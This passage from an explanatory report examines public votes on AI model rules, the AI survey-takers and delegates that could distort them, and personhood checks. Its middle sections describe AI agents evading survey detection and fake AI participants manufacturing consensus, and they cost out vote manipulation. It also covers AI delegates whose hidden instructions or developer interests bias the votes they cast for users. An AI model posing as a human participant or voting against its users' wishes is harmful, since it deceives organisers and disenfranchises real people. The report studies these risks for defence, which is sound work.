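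OpenAI then had another AI model rank the same answers according to the specification. The model's rankings matched people's about 80% of the time, and OpenAI concluded that the public largely supported its existing rules. But OpenAI had previously trained the model on data about human preferences, and the match may be partly due to that training rather than to the specification expressing people's views.

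The largest disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. In the second, an AI model drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranking model closer to participants' choices. The researcher found some subtleties that the automated method missed, such as participants' wish for models to detect indirect signs of suicidal intent.

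Participants supplied evidence, and OpenAI staff adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant, and lists this among the exercise's limitations. OpenAI kept control of the decisions in this exercise, although *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves.

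### Global Dialogues and the exercises of 2026

The Collective Intelligence Project ran six Global Dialogues in 2025 with over 10,000 participants, according to its annual review, *Democracy and AI*. It recruits people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. *Global Dialogues* describes sessions of 15 to 60 minutes in which participants discuss AI on an online platform. They can also vote on one another's ideas.

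The organisation reports that Meta, the AI developer Cohere and several public bodies used the results to question their assumptions and plan tests of AI models. It also builds such tests from public priorities. For example, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 107 criteria for judging political bias, with over 70% agreement across the groups. The organisation says its tests influenced how developers adjusted and released models, but gives no example of a rule that a developer changed.

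In Round 9, the Collective Intelligence Project asked people about AI in democracy. Only 8.4% most wanted another person to make community decisions on their behalf, and 3.7% most wanted an AI to do so. About half preferred to decide for themselves, with an AI to help them understand the issues. This suggests limited demand for delegated voting, though people may feel differently about delegating a vote they can take back at any time. Nearly half said one of the main things stopping them from having a say was that their view would not change anything.

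For its largest public exercise reported in 2026, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users how they used AI, what they hoped for and what they feared. Anthropic reported the exercise in March, and participants came from 159 countries, according to its *2026 Public Benefit Report*. They needed a Claude account and had to be interested in being interviewed. The company asked the questions and interpreted the answers, and participants did not vote or choose between proposed rules.

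Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced a new version of its constitution in *Claude's new constitution*. Many people inside and outside the company contributed, as did several Claude models. Landemore objects that Anthropic did not consult the tens of millions of people who use Claude. She points to Meta's 2023 and 2024 discussion forums on generative AI, each with over 1,000 participants, as a model that Anthropic could expand.

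None of these exercises used quadratic or delegated voting to set the rules of a deployed model, though Inclusive.AI came closest. One practical obstacle may be that people with a fixed budget of credits need to know all the options before deciding how to spend it, whereas a Polis participant can vote on 38 of 275 statements and still provide useful information.

### Steering the result without a false vote

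An organiser can influence a result by choosing who participates, even if every participant is a real person who votes honestly. In round 9 of Global Dialogues, 67% of participants were under 35. Suppose 60% of people under 35 support a clause, compared with 40% of older people. A panel with the round 9 age mix would approve the clause with 53% in favour, while a panel with 40% of its members under 35 would reject it with 48% in favour.

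The available options matter just as much. In OpenAI's exercise, participants could rank only answers that the company had generated. In the Polis experiment, people could write their own statements, but moderators removed some as irrelevant. They removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity because the model had no means of doing so. An AI agent with access to email now could, so the same statement would raise a serious policy question. Moderators can settle such questions without a vote by deciding which statements are relevant.

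Small changes in wording can also alter what people agreed to. To use the public's statements in training, Huang and colleagues rewrote "AI should be respectful" as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The original sets a minimum standard, while the new version asks for as much respect as possible. Someone who wanted a polite but blunt model could support the first and oppose the second.

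The organisers merged similar public statements so that an idea would not gain extra weight in training merely because several people had submitted it. But Anthropic's own list repeated some ideas, and the word "harmless" appeared in it six times, so the company's concerns could gain weight through repetition in a way the public's could not. The organisers also kept only enough statements to match the 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's list, so the company's document determined how many of the public's ideas were included.

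These choices do not show bad faith. Huang and colleagues had two or three people independently separate or merge ideas, and they published the votes and their calculations, so anyone can apply a different cut-off and see which statements would have qualified. OpenAI also published its participants' responses. Such data helps outsiders detect a biased selection or summary, but they can't tell from it why a company's internal reviewers rejected a popular proposal.

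In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues tested a display that let people explore others' views and hear about the experiences behind them. All 181 participants in the randomised experiment encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences, yet those who used the display considered the process more legitimate. Such a display could help people accept a fair defeat, but an organiser could also use it to make people feel better about a process without giving them any more influence over it.

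### Who should have the last word

OpenAI has good reasons for reviewing public proposals before adopting them. Participants judged individual answers and did not have to consider what would happen if a model applied the same rule for millions of people. A person might reasonably allow one persuasive political message without wanting a model to produce targeted propaganda on a large scale. Someone who approved of erotic content might not have considered children's safety or emotional dependence. OpenAI also has to consider whether a model can recognise a user's intent well enough to follow a proposed rule.

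Some of these problems came from the design of the exercise. OpenAI could have explained the wider risks to participants and asked them to vote on the final proposals. It is harder to let the public decide what is technically feasible, but the company could publish its reasons for each rejection and let independent experts examine them. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to the highest-ranking rules in its specification. It could still make a narrower commitment to accept the public's decision on ordinary defaults, such as how to portray a nurse.

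Others want the public to have formal authority. One Project's *How to Make AI* proposes giving citizens' assemblies the power to set binding goals and limits for AI. In these assemblies, people chosen by lottery hear from experts and discuss an issue before deciding. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes an assembly on how fast companies should develop more powerful AI, independent of both those companies and national governments. Landemore and Tang argue that rivals would find it easier to slow down together if they all trusted whoever was checking on them, and that evaluators hired by the companies could not earn this trust.

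In Landemore's broader plan, AI models would first consult people around the world and draft a set of principles within months. People would then discuss the draft online, and citizens' assemblies could later approve, change or replace it. The result would carry moral and political weight, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but no court could enforce it. AI companies would organise the process at first. Landemore recognises that their models could narrow the range of views or make it hard to trace how public comments became a draft. The later assemblies are meant to correct this, but they would start from a text that the companies' models had written.

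A binding vote would stop a developer from ignoring the result. It would also give the developer a stronger reason to influence the sample and the options, and outsiders a stronger reason to attack the vote. Someone other than the developer would therefore need to run it, and there would need to be a way to enforce the result. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes a similar gap in plans by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a joint safety body. The companies modelled it on the self-regulatory body for US stockbrokers, but that body answers to a government regulator, and the new one would not.

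Assemblies can also produce results that are too vague to enforce. DemNext, which works on citizens' assemblies, makes this criticism of a global assembly on climate change, whose declaration consisted of seven broad statements with little evident effect. An assembly that asked AI models to be "fair" would leave the developer to decide what fairness required. If it instead asked image models to vary the gender of nurses and CEOs when users don't specify it, the decision would be much easier to enforce, because anyone with access to the model could check a few hundred images.

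## Tests of AI systems as participants and voters

When Anthropic and OpenAI recruited panels, they assumed that a person gave each answer. AI systems can undermine that assumption in two ways. An AI-generated participant takes a place meant for a person, so an organiser needs to know how often this happens and whether anyone would notice. An AI delegate votes on behalf of a person who has authorised it, so the organiser needs to know whether it votes as that person would.

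### An AI survey-taker

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes online surveys. It gives a language model, usually OpenAI's o4-mini, an invented person's age, education, income and home state. It also records earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. One invented 88-year-old reported having three children but spending no time at children's sports events, because hers had grown up.

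Westwood gave the program 20 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading, 300 times each. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. Some surveys also include tasks that are easy for an AI system but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution. The program declined 97.7% of these.

Westwood took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents, and calculated how many fake respondents would have changed the leading candidate. It took between 10 and 52, depending on the poll. In a poll of 1,599 people, a lead of one percentage point is about 16 people, so 17 fakes who all back the other candidate would reverse it. Each completed survey cost about five cents, so 52 fakes would cost about $2.60.

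Nobody put fake respondents into those polls, and Westwood notes that an attacker would also need accounts on the panel and an invitation to the poll. To save time, Westwood collected the answers directly from the language model, without running the part of the program that fills in the web page. The pass rate therefore measures only how often the answers looked human, not whether the behaviour did.

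Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing a single survey is much easier than staying on a managed panel. Companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch follow each member over many surveys and look for accounts that behave alike. One of the critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. However, it does little to protect an open vote on AI behaviour if anyone can register through a link, because the organiser has no history to check and is close to the situation that Westwood tested.

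### Audits of survey panels

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues looked for AI agents on seven online survey platforms (*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, 2026). They first gave a survey with 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, to learn which tests real people fail. Some tests were useless because they flagged more than 16% of these people. The five best tests together flagged 2.4% of the people and every commercial AI agent that had only simple instructions.

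| Source of responses | Number | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 100 | 41.0% |

A failure doesn't prove that an AI agent took the survey, because a person at home who pastes in text or looks up an answer can also fail. People recruited through Prolific, which supplies the participants for Global Dialogues, did not differ significantly from those tested in person.

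Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes another audit, funded by Prolific. The audit flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific's detection tool had made no mistakes on 249 test surveys. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outside researchers examine the tool.

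Zhang and colleagues also invited experts to build agents that could escape detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers had not seen the survey. A seventh designer, who knew every test and could practise on the survey, built an agent whose final version was never caught. This agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run, while participants earned $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such agents are too slow and expensive to be common on survey platforms.

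That argument works well for people who take surveys for money, but someone who wants to change a model's defaults does not need to earn a fee. In the quadratic vote on 25 clauses, 200 fake accounts matched 1,000 real voters on a single clause. Running those accounts at $6.23 each would cost about $1,250, plus the cost of opening them. A food supplement company could easily afford that. The organiser's best protection would be to keep changing the tests, because the successful designer had known them in advance.

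Checking the text of answers would not be enough to detect AI participants. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) generated AI responses to three real surveys and compared them with genuine ones. Existing text detectors easily spotted careless AI use, but performed close to chance when an agent played the same invented person throughout. The agents still left traces in their behaviour across a whole survey, and a detector that combined several of these traces scored 0.14 higher than the best existing one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

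Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three older screening methods (trap questions, a commercial screening system and a comparison with lists of registered voters) on a November 2024 survey of 11,114 Americans. None reliably solved the problem of bogus respondents, and the comparison with voter lists made the results less accurate because it removed genuine respondents.

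### Real people with a chatbot's opinions

Real participants can also let a chatbot answer for them. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured how often this happens by comparing the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who had shared both and used ChatGPT at least weekly. Between December 2022 and February 2026, the participants made 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies, and ChatGPT contributed to the answers in 1% of those submissions. Over two-thirds of the participants had used it this way at least once, but 21 people accounted for 64% of the cases.

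ChatGPT supplied an attitude, preference or other personal answer in 55% of the submissions where participants used it. They ran little risk in doing so, because researchers approved payment in all 60 cases where the instructions had clearly forbidden AI and a decision was on record. The true rate of AI use may be higher, because Sehgal and colleagues had no histories from other chatbots, which most participants also used.

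Other estimates are much higher, partly because researchers measure different things. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted on a page with an open question, though some may have done so for reasons other than using AI. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, used several clues, including pasting, and suspected AI help in under 10% of responses on Prolific but over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They suspected nobody in a group of 50 Prolific participants they had asked not to use AI, so organisers should at least ask participants not to use it.

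Participants' use of AI would make the evidence circular in an exercise like OpenAI's collective alignment. If some participants had asked ChatGPT how to rank the answers, OpenAI would have been treating its own model's rankings as the public's. If this affected 1% of responses, it would hardly matter, but at 20% the reported match between the public's views and OpenAI's rules would be hard to interpret.

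### Floods of comments, and what AI adds

Recruited panels on the better platforms look fairly safe for now, but open surveys do not. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that researchers launched in September 2025 and promoted partly through social media. They expected about 60 responses and got 32 in the first three weeks. The total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth week, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses. If each response had been a vote, genuine participants could have cast less than 2% of the total.

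Fake comments were a problem in public consultations before language models could write them. In 2017, the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, received over 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. The New York attorney general's office concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had produced about 8.5 million of them in support of repeal, and one college student had submitted 7.7 million opposing it.

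Many of those comments repeated the same text, which made them easier to find. Limited English also made some human fraud easy to spot. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports the researcher Litman's finding that many apparent bots were people abroad who spoke little English and filled in surveys for money.

AI-generated participants can avoid both weaknesses. Westwood measured how similar the program's answers to each open political question were to one another, on a scale from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones, and found an average of about 0.07. The program also answered in correct English when its instructions were in Russian, Mandarin or Korean.

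Suppose 50 fake participants join an exercise like Anthropic's on Polis and argue for a weaker clause on medical advice. One describes a three-month wait for an appointment, another the price of a visit, and a third a mother who can't speak to her doctor in her own language. Each has already voted on 30 other statements in ways that fit its story. Neither a filter for duplicates nor a moderator looking for nonsense catches any of them. If the exercise includes a discussion, several of the fake participants can reply when a real participant objects, and refer to their own comments from the week before.

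The damage can then go beyond 50 false votes, because real participants may change their minds when so many others seem to agree. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) calls this "synthetic consensus" and warns that it could seem to include people from opposing political camps. This is a particular problem for Polis, which rewards agreement across groups. Fake accounts that usually vote like the smaller group could make it look as if that group supported a statement.

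*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) uses the word "swarm" only for groups of AI accounts that act at least partly on their own. The 50 accounts above would not need to act on their own, since one person could direct them all. Much of this literature describes what such groups could do. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, for instance, Altman (2026) imagines AI-generated mothers, soldiers and factory workers who create a false impression of popular agreement before a referendum in 2029. No one knows how often this has happened in real consultations, and successful cases would be the hardest to count.

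Fake accounts can also crowd out knowledge that only real participants have. In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) point out that an AI agent can write at length about a shampoo it has never used. An account posing as a blind user could likewise convincingly describe problems with an image model, and a developer might fix those instead of the ones blind people have.

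### How well an AI delegate knows its voter

An AI delegate could read 25 clauses of a model specification, which few people will do. It could also do the quadratic arithmetic that confused some participants in experiments. But it would need information about what its voter wants and, under quadratic voting, how much she cares about each clause.

Research on digital twins, AI models set up to answer as particular people would, gives reason for doubt. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which the twins did not reproduce the views of the people they imitated. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found that twins also estimated overall public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion page, *How well synthetic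 samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that AI respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups and make some opinions look almost universal.

An AI delegate with these faults might assume, because its voter is a young Democrat, that she wants image models to vary the gender of nurses. It might then spend 64 of her credits on a question she hardly cares about. It could avoid the mistake by asking her first, but each question would reduce the time it saves her.

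*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024; published in *EPJ Data Science* in 2026) tested language models as voters. The study gave several models descriptions of real voters, drawn partly from surveys around the vote in Aarau, and compared the models' ballots with those of the people they represented. It also checked whether the models' ballots would have produced the same winners. The models' choices were less consistent with people's on complex ballots, such as those with points to distribute, than on simple ones, and quadratic ballots are even more complex.

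### Limiting the damage with equal shares

Majumdar and colleagues found that these errors changed the results less under proportional methods such as equal shares, which Aarau used to choose its projects. Equal shares gives each voter an equal part of the budget, and a project wins if its supporters can pay for it from their combined parts.

Suppose 100 voters choose five projects that all cost the same, so paying for one takes 20 voters' shares. Sixty support the projects on one list and 40 support those on another. If the five most popular projects win, the larger group gets all five. Under equal shares, the larger group can pay for three and the smaller group for two.

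Now suppose everyone uses an AI delegate, and 12 delegates from the larger group mistakenly vote for the second list, making the count 48 to 52. Under the popularity rule, all five winners change. Under equal shares, each group can pay for two projects and has some money left over. Even if the fifth project goes to the second list, only one of the five winners changes.

This protection depends on having several winners. The specification can contain only one default for how to portray a nurse, so a small error could still reverse the whole decision. Equal shares would suit a vote with several winners, such as choosing which 10 of 40 proposed changes a developer should work on first.

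Majumdar and colleagues also simulated elections in which some people abstained and AI models voted in their place. With proportional methods, the AI votes brought the result closer to what it would have been if everyone had voted. Pournaras presents this as a way to protect democracy from low turnout.

Having AI systems vote for people who abstain is risky, because those people have not necessarily authorised anyone to vote for them. Without their permission, the AI system would not be their delegate, and the organiser would be counting votes that nobody had cast. The people who most need representation could also be represented worst if the models make larger errors for some groups, as the twins did in Smith's study. Few participants in Global Dialogues named an AI as their first choice for making community decisions. An organiser could instead offer AI delegates only to people who ask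 for one.

### Three thousand assistants and one model

Random errors by AI delegates partly cancel out, but shared errors do not. Li and Pournaras warned of shared errors when several voters delegate to the same model, though it may be hard to tell that they are using the same one.

Suppose 10,000 people vote on a clause about medical advice, and 53% prefer wording A to wording B. Thirty per cent of the voters use a personal AI assistant, and their preferences split the same way as everyone else's. The assistants have different names and come from different companies, but all run on one underlying model. That model is biased towards B, so the assistants vote for B on behalf of one in five users who would have chosen A.

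| Votes | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 people who vote themselves | 3,710 | 3,290 |
| 3,000 assistants, if accurate | 1,590 | 1,410 |
| Total with accurate assistants | 5,300 | 4,700 |
| 3,000 assistants with the shared bias | 1,272 | 1,728 |
| Total with biased assistants | 4,982 | 5,018 |

Wording B wins by 36 votes, although the model voted correctly for nearly 90% of its users. The model is a new kind of super-voter. It has influence over 3,000 votes, but the delegation record lists 3,000 separate delegates with one vote each. The measures that revealed concentration in the Pirate Party and on Uniswap would therefore show none here, and a cap on votes per delegate would have no effect.

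The danger is similar on questions with a correct answer. If 10,000 people make mistakes independently, chance typically moves the share of correct votes by at most half a percentage point, but it can move the share by as much as 15 points if 3,000 of them are always right or wrong together.

Someone could also create such a bias on purpose. Westwood asked the AI survey-taker to name America's main military rival, and it named China 86.3% of the time. After Westwood added one sentence telling it never to give answers that were negative towards China, this fell to 11.7%. Companies often give their assistants standing instructions that users can't see. An update to those instructions or to the model could shift thousands of votes overnight without any user changing her delegation.

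An organiser could require assistants to disclose which model they run on, then compare that model's votes with its users' own. In the example, if 500 randomly chosen users also voted for themselves, the comparison would show about 53 votes moved from A to B and none moved the other way. Each clause would need its own check, because a model that is accurate on 24 clauses may be biased on the 25th.

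Software can already vote in DAOs, so they could be a natural place to study how AI systems behave as participants and voters. But in *Toward Web 4.0*, a review of AI agents on blockchains, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) found only isolated studies of AI in governance and no general account of the security risks when AI agents take part.

### When models help decide the rules for models

A vote on a model specification creates a conflict of interest that a vote on a park would not, because the company that trains the voting assistant may also have to obey the result. For example, a developer that earns more from heavy use would prefer a weak version of a clause requiring models to discourage people from chatting for hours, and its assistant might be voting on that clause for millions of people.

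This conflict can arise without bad intentions, because developers train their models to follow the existing specification, and that training can outweigh the information a model has about the person it represents. In one of Westwood's tests, the program answered questions about desire for chaos on behalf of invented people, and it didn't endorse two of the statements for any of them. Westwood thinks the model's safety training was probably part of the cause. A small change to the instructions fixed the problem.

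On a public ballot, the same tendency would favour the current rules where people most want to change them. For example, OpenAI's rules on political content were among those that participants in collective alignment disagreed with most. A model trained on those rules might vote to keep them, even on behalf of users who had told it they disagreed.

A developer could bar its own models from voting on its specification, but the votes of a rival's model would reflect the rival's interests. A safer rule would let assistants explain the clauses and suggest votes, but require users to confirm them. This would also suit the many Global Dialogues participants who wanted an AI's help but preferred to decide for themselves. Users might still approve 25 suggestions without reading them, so the organiser could ask for a separate decision on the few clauses in which the developer has the most at stake.

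## Checking who is human, or choosing participants by lot

An organiser can limit fake participants by opening the vote to anyone who provides proof of personhood. Alternatively, the organiser can draw names at random from a list the attacker doesn't control, such as a population register, and let only those people vote.

### Scanning irises

World ID, developed by Tools for Humanity, tells people apart by their irises. A person visits an Orb, a device about the size of a basketball. According to World's own description, quoted in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb photographs her eyes and face to confirm that she is real and turns the images into an iris code. If the code matches an earlier one, she can't get a second ID. The Orb then encrypts the images, sends them to her phone and deletes its own copies. She doesn't give her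 name, according to *Prevent Double Human* by signumgc, who visited an Orb event. When she later registers for a vote, her phone can prove that she holds a valid World ID without revealing which one.

About 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). In July, Eightco (2026), an investor in the project, put the number scanned at over 18 million, or about one person in 450 worldwide. The app became available in more than 150 countries in October, but users must still visit an Orb to prove personhood (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*).

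People in some countries cannot make such a visit. Thailand banned the scans in November 2025 and ordered the company to delete 1.2 million of them. Smalley (2025) reports in *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* that Brazil, the Philippines, Indonesia and Kenya had already imposed bans. heise online's *Data protection violation* reports that Colombia has also ordered a shutdown. Some of these measures may be temporary, but while one is in force, a vote that requires World ID would exclude most people in that country.

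The main objection is privacy, since nobody can replace a stolen iris. A Bavarian regulator reprimanded World for keeping unencrypted iris codes in a database for almost ten months, and in December 2024 ordered it to delete the codes it had collected. World appealed. According to DL News' *Sam Altman’s World pauses operations in Germany as company overhauls iris-scanning stations*, it now encrypts the data and spreads it over servers at several institutions, so that no single institution can identify anybody. Consent is also in doubt. Thailand's Department of Special Investigation concluded in *MOJ, MDES, and DSI updated on the case of World Coin* (2026) that most Thai participants had come for the free cryptocurrency and either misunderstood what they were agreeing to or didn't know their consent was needed.

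The free cryptocurrency also created a trade in accounts. Gizmodo reported that buyers in China paid as little as $30 in 2023 for World IDs from people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere. A year later, *Queues spotted in S’pore as people get their eyes scanned for cryptocurrency* (Sun and Chia, 2024) described migrant workers queuing at a Singapore mall on an agent's instructions. One worker said they each received about S$45 for handing over their accounts. Singapore's police later investigated seven people over such trading, according to *Seven under Singapore police probe for allegedly buying and selling Worldcoin accounts* (The Star, 2024).

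In Berlin, recruiters gave refugees, homeless people and drug users cheap phones, paid them up to €50 to have their eyes scanned, then took the phones back. DL News' *Worldcoin’s eyeball-scanning stations were gamed by hustlers who exploited the homeless* estimates that one group may have collected 95,000 tokens in two months. At 13 tokens per new user, that would be about 7,300 accounts, though the estimate depends on an unnamed source. World responded by testing a face check for opening the app. The check would make a sold phone less useful, but a seller who stayed nearby could still unlock it.

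Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded World. If OpenAI used World ID in a vote on its own model specification, he would run the company that had to follow the result and have ties to the company that admitted the voters.

### Vouching, stamps and official credentials

BrightID has people who know each other connect through its app, and each connection carries a digital signature. The connections form a map of who knows whom, which programs such as SybilRank search for fake accounts, as the student report web3classdao describes. An attacker can link fake accounts to one another at will but can persuade few real people to vouch for them. SybilRank therefore starts from trusted accounts and spreads that trust along the connections, so little of it reaches a cluster of fakes with only a few links to everyone else.

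The organiser still has to choose how much trust is enough. BrightID acknowledges in its white paper that raising the threshold keeps out more fakes but also rejects more real people. It proposes planting simulated fakes in the map to find an acceptable balance. Someone with few acquaintances on the app may fail at any sensible threshold, and a small, close-knit community can look like a cluster of fakes, as Gitcoin found among its donors. Aura, the newer vouching system, asks for no official ID, selfie or other biometric, but a map of acquaintances can itself be sensitive, for instance for members of a persecuted group.

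Human Passport, formerly Gitcoin Passport, combines many weaker signs that a user is human. Users collect "stamps" by showing that they control certain accounts or have passed other services' checks, and each stamp adds to a score. Human Passport's *BrightID Stamp (Retired)* describes a stamp that required a BrightID video check, took two to three hours and lasted 90 days. During that time, the same BrightID account couldn't raise the score of a second blockchain wallet. Human Passport dropped the stamp in January 2026.

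Bennett and colleagues warn that attackers can collect stamps for fake accounts or buy them ready-made. In 2026 Passport's operator, the Holonym Foundation (2026), was also giving users points for activities such as signing a declaration. If the points became valuable, they could attract fake accounts, as free tokens did at Gitcoin. Passport users sign in with an Ethereum account, which most people don't have, and each stamp links that account to another part of their online lives.

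Official credentials could reach far more people, because governments already have records of most residents. In 2024, Adler and co-authors proposed "personhood credentials", which would let people prove that they are real without giving their names. A government office or other trusted body would check a person's documents once and put a signed credential on her phone. When she registered for a vote, the phone would combine a secret in the credential with the name of the vote to make a pseudonym, and prove that the pseudonym came from a valid credential. A second attempt to register for the same vote would produce the same pseudonym and be rejected. Her pseudonym in any other vote would be different, so nobody could link her registrations.

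The cryptography is still at an early stage. Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) present *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* as the start of a rigorous foundation. Cryptography also can't solve some of the problems. People without identity documents would have no credential, while a person with two nationalities might get two. In a worldwide vote on an AI model, a government could also issue credentials to citizens who don't exist.

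### Real people, rented accounts

*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) argues that digital identity is too exposed to exclusion, theft and coercion to support democratic votes. It explores "pseudonym parties" as an alternative. People gather in person, and each leaves with one anonymous token. All the gatherings happen at the same time, so nobody can attend two and collect a second token.

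Idena, a blockchain launched in 2019, applied the same idea online. Every one to three weeks, all its members had to solve six picture puzzles at the same time, within two minutes. Few people could manage two accounts in that time, and hardly anyone could manage three. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, found that the puzzles kept bots out until at least May 2022, but warned that newer AI models might solve them.

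Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked 20% of each member's rewards, and anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw this money, but doing so ended the account's verified status. A buyer therefore risked losing both the money and the verified status if the seller kept a copy of the key.

Operators got round this by recruiting real people, who solved the puzzles, handed over their keys and, at best, received a payment each time. The rewards at stake were only $2 to $14 for about half an hour of work. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%. Some groups were cooperatives, but Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that "puppeteers" ran most of them. Nikulin founded Idena and Berman holds its tokens, so neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate its failure.

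A vote on a model specification that used Idena's check would have counted these accounts as separate people, which in a sense they were. No personhood check avoids this problem, because such a check can show that a person exists but not that she wrote the answer or that nobody paid her for it. World now lets verified people lend their World ID to AI agents through a tool called AgentKit, according to signumgc. An organiser who knew about the agent could treat it as an AI delegate, but one who saw only a valid World ID would count its answers as a person's.

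### The price of overturning a result

Suppose an attacker wants to overturn a lead of *M* votes on one clause. If each account has *B* credits and spends them all there, it casts √*B* votes, so she needs about *M*/√*B* accounts. At a price of *k* per credential, the attack costs about

*k* · *M*/√*B*.

If the lead is 3,000 votes and each account gets 100 credits, she needs 300 accounts to tie and 301 to win. The table starts with an illustrative price and then uses the prices reported for World IDs.

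| Price per credential | Basis | Cost of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | Illustrative | $1,500 |
| $30 | Lowest reported black-market price, 2023 | $9,000 |
| S$45 (about $34) | Payment to migrant workers in Singapore, 2024 | About $10,000 |
| €50 | Highest payment to recruits in Berlin, 2024 | €15,000 |

These prices are rough guides. Payments to recruits leave out the middleman's costs and profit, but the Berlin recruiters also received tokens worth roughly $100 for each scan, so they could make a profit before anyone used the accounts to vote. The token later lost over 85% of its value, and the queues disappeared. An identity service that pays people to join therefore also subsidises attackers, and if it pays in tokens, the subsidy rises and falls with their price.

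The check deters an attacker only if the attack costs more than changing the clause is worth to her. If the change is worth *V*, *k* must be greater than *V*√*B*/*M*. For a food supplement company that would gain $100,000 from weaker medical advice, each credential would have to cost more than $333, about ten times what the Singapore workers received.

On a ballot with 25 clauses, an attacker would again need five times as many fake accounts under one person, one vote as under quadratic voting. At $30 per credential, this would raise the cost from $9,000 to $45,000.

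The rule treats *k* as fixed, which is reasonable for 300 accounts out of 18 million but not for very large purchases. *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* suggests measuring what an attacker would pay for a second approved key, a third and so on. Ideally a person's first key would be free and a second would be impossible to get at any price. An organiser could estimate the actual prices by hiring testers to buy credentials before the vote. The estimate should allow for reuse, because an attacker who pays $30 for a permanent credential and uses it in ten votes pays $3 per vote.

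### Drawing names from a register

A random draw weakens the attack because the attacker can't choose which of her accounts take part. Suppose 300 people on a register of 50 million have sold her their credentials. In the open quadratic vote, they would cast 3,000 votes. In a draw of 1,000 people, she can expect 0.006 of a seat. To expect ten seats, she would have to control 500,000 people. Fake accounts don't help her, because opening one doesn't add a name to the register.

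A random draw from a poor list gives much weaker protection, because the protection comes from the list. Commercial survey panels recruit volunteers, and AI survey-takers can volunteer too. A developer's list of users has the same weakness. If an attacker's fake accounts make up 1% of either list, she can expect 1% of the invitations, and a larger share of the seats if her accounts always accept while most people refuse.

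The United States has no national population register, so an organiser there might draw postal addresses and then choose one adult in each household. Registers and address lists also miss some people, especially those who are homeless or have recently moved. No single register covers the worldwide users of an AI model, so a global panel would need separate draws in many countries and would leave some out.

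Refusals are probably a bigger threat to a representative panel than fakes. Suppose the public is evenly split on a clause, but 6% of its supporters accept the invitation and only 4% of its opponents do. The panel will then be about 60% in favour. Organisers often correct for this by selecting among the volunteers to match the population's age, sex, region and education. That won't help if, among people of the same age and education, those who like AI are keener to come. Organisers can reduce the gap by paying members and covering childcare. They can also ask a few questions about AI in the invitation and use the answers to balance opinions on the panel.

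Even with no refusals, chance affects the result. If 52% of the public supports a clause, a random panel of 1,000 will have a majority against it about one time in ten. A panel of 100 will do so about a third of the time. An organiser could treat close results as ties and send them to a second panel.

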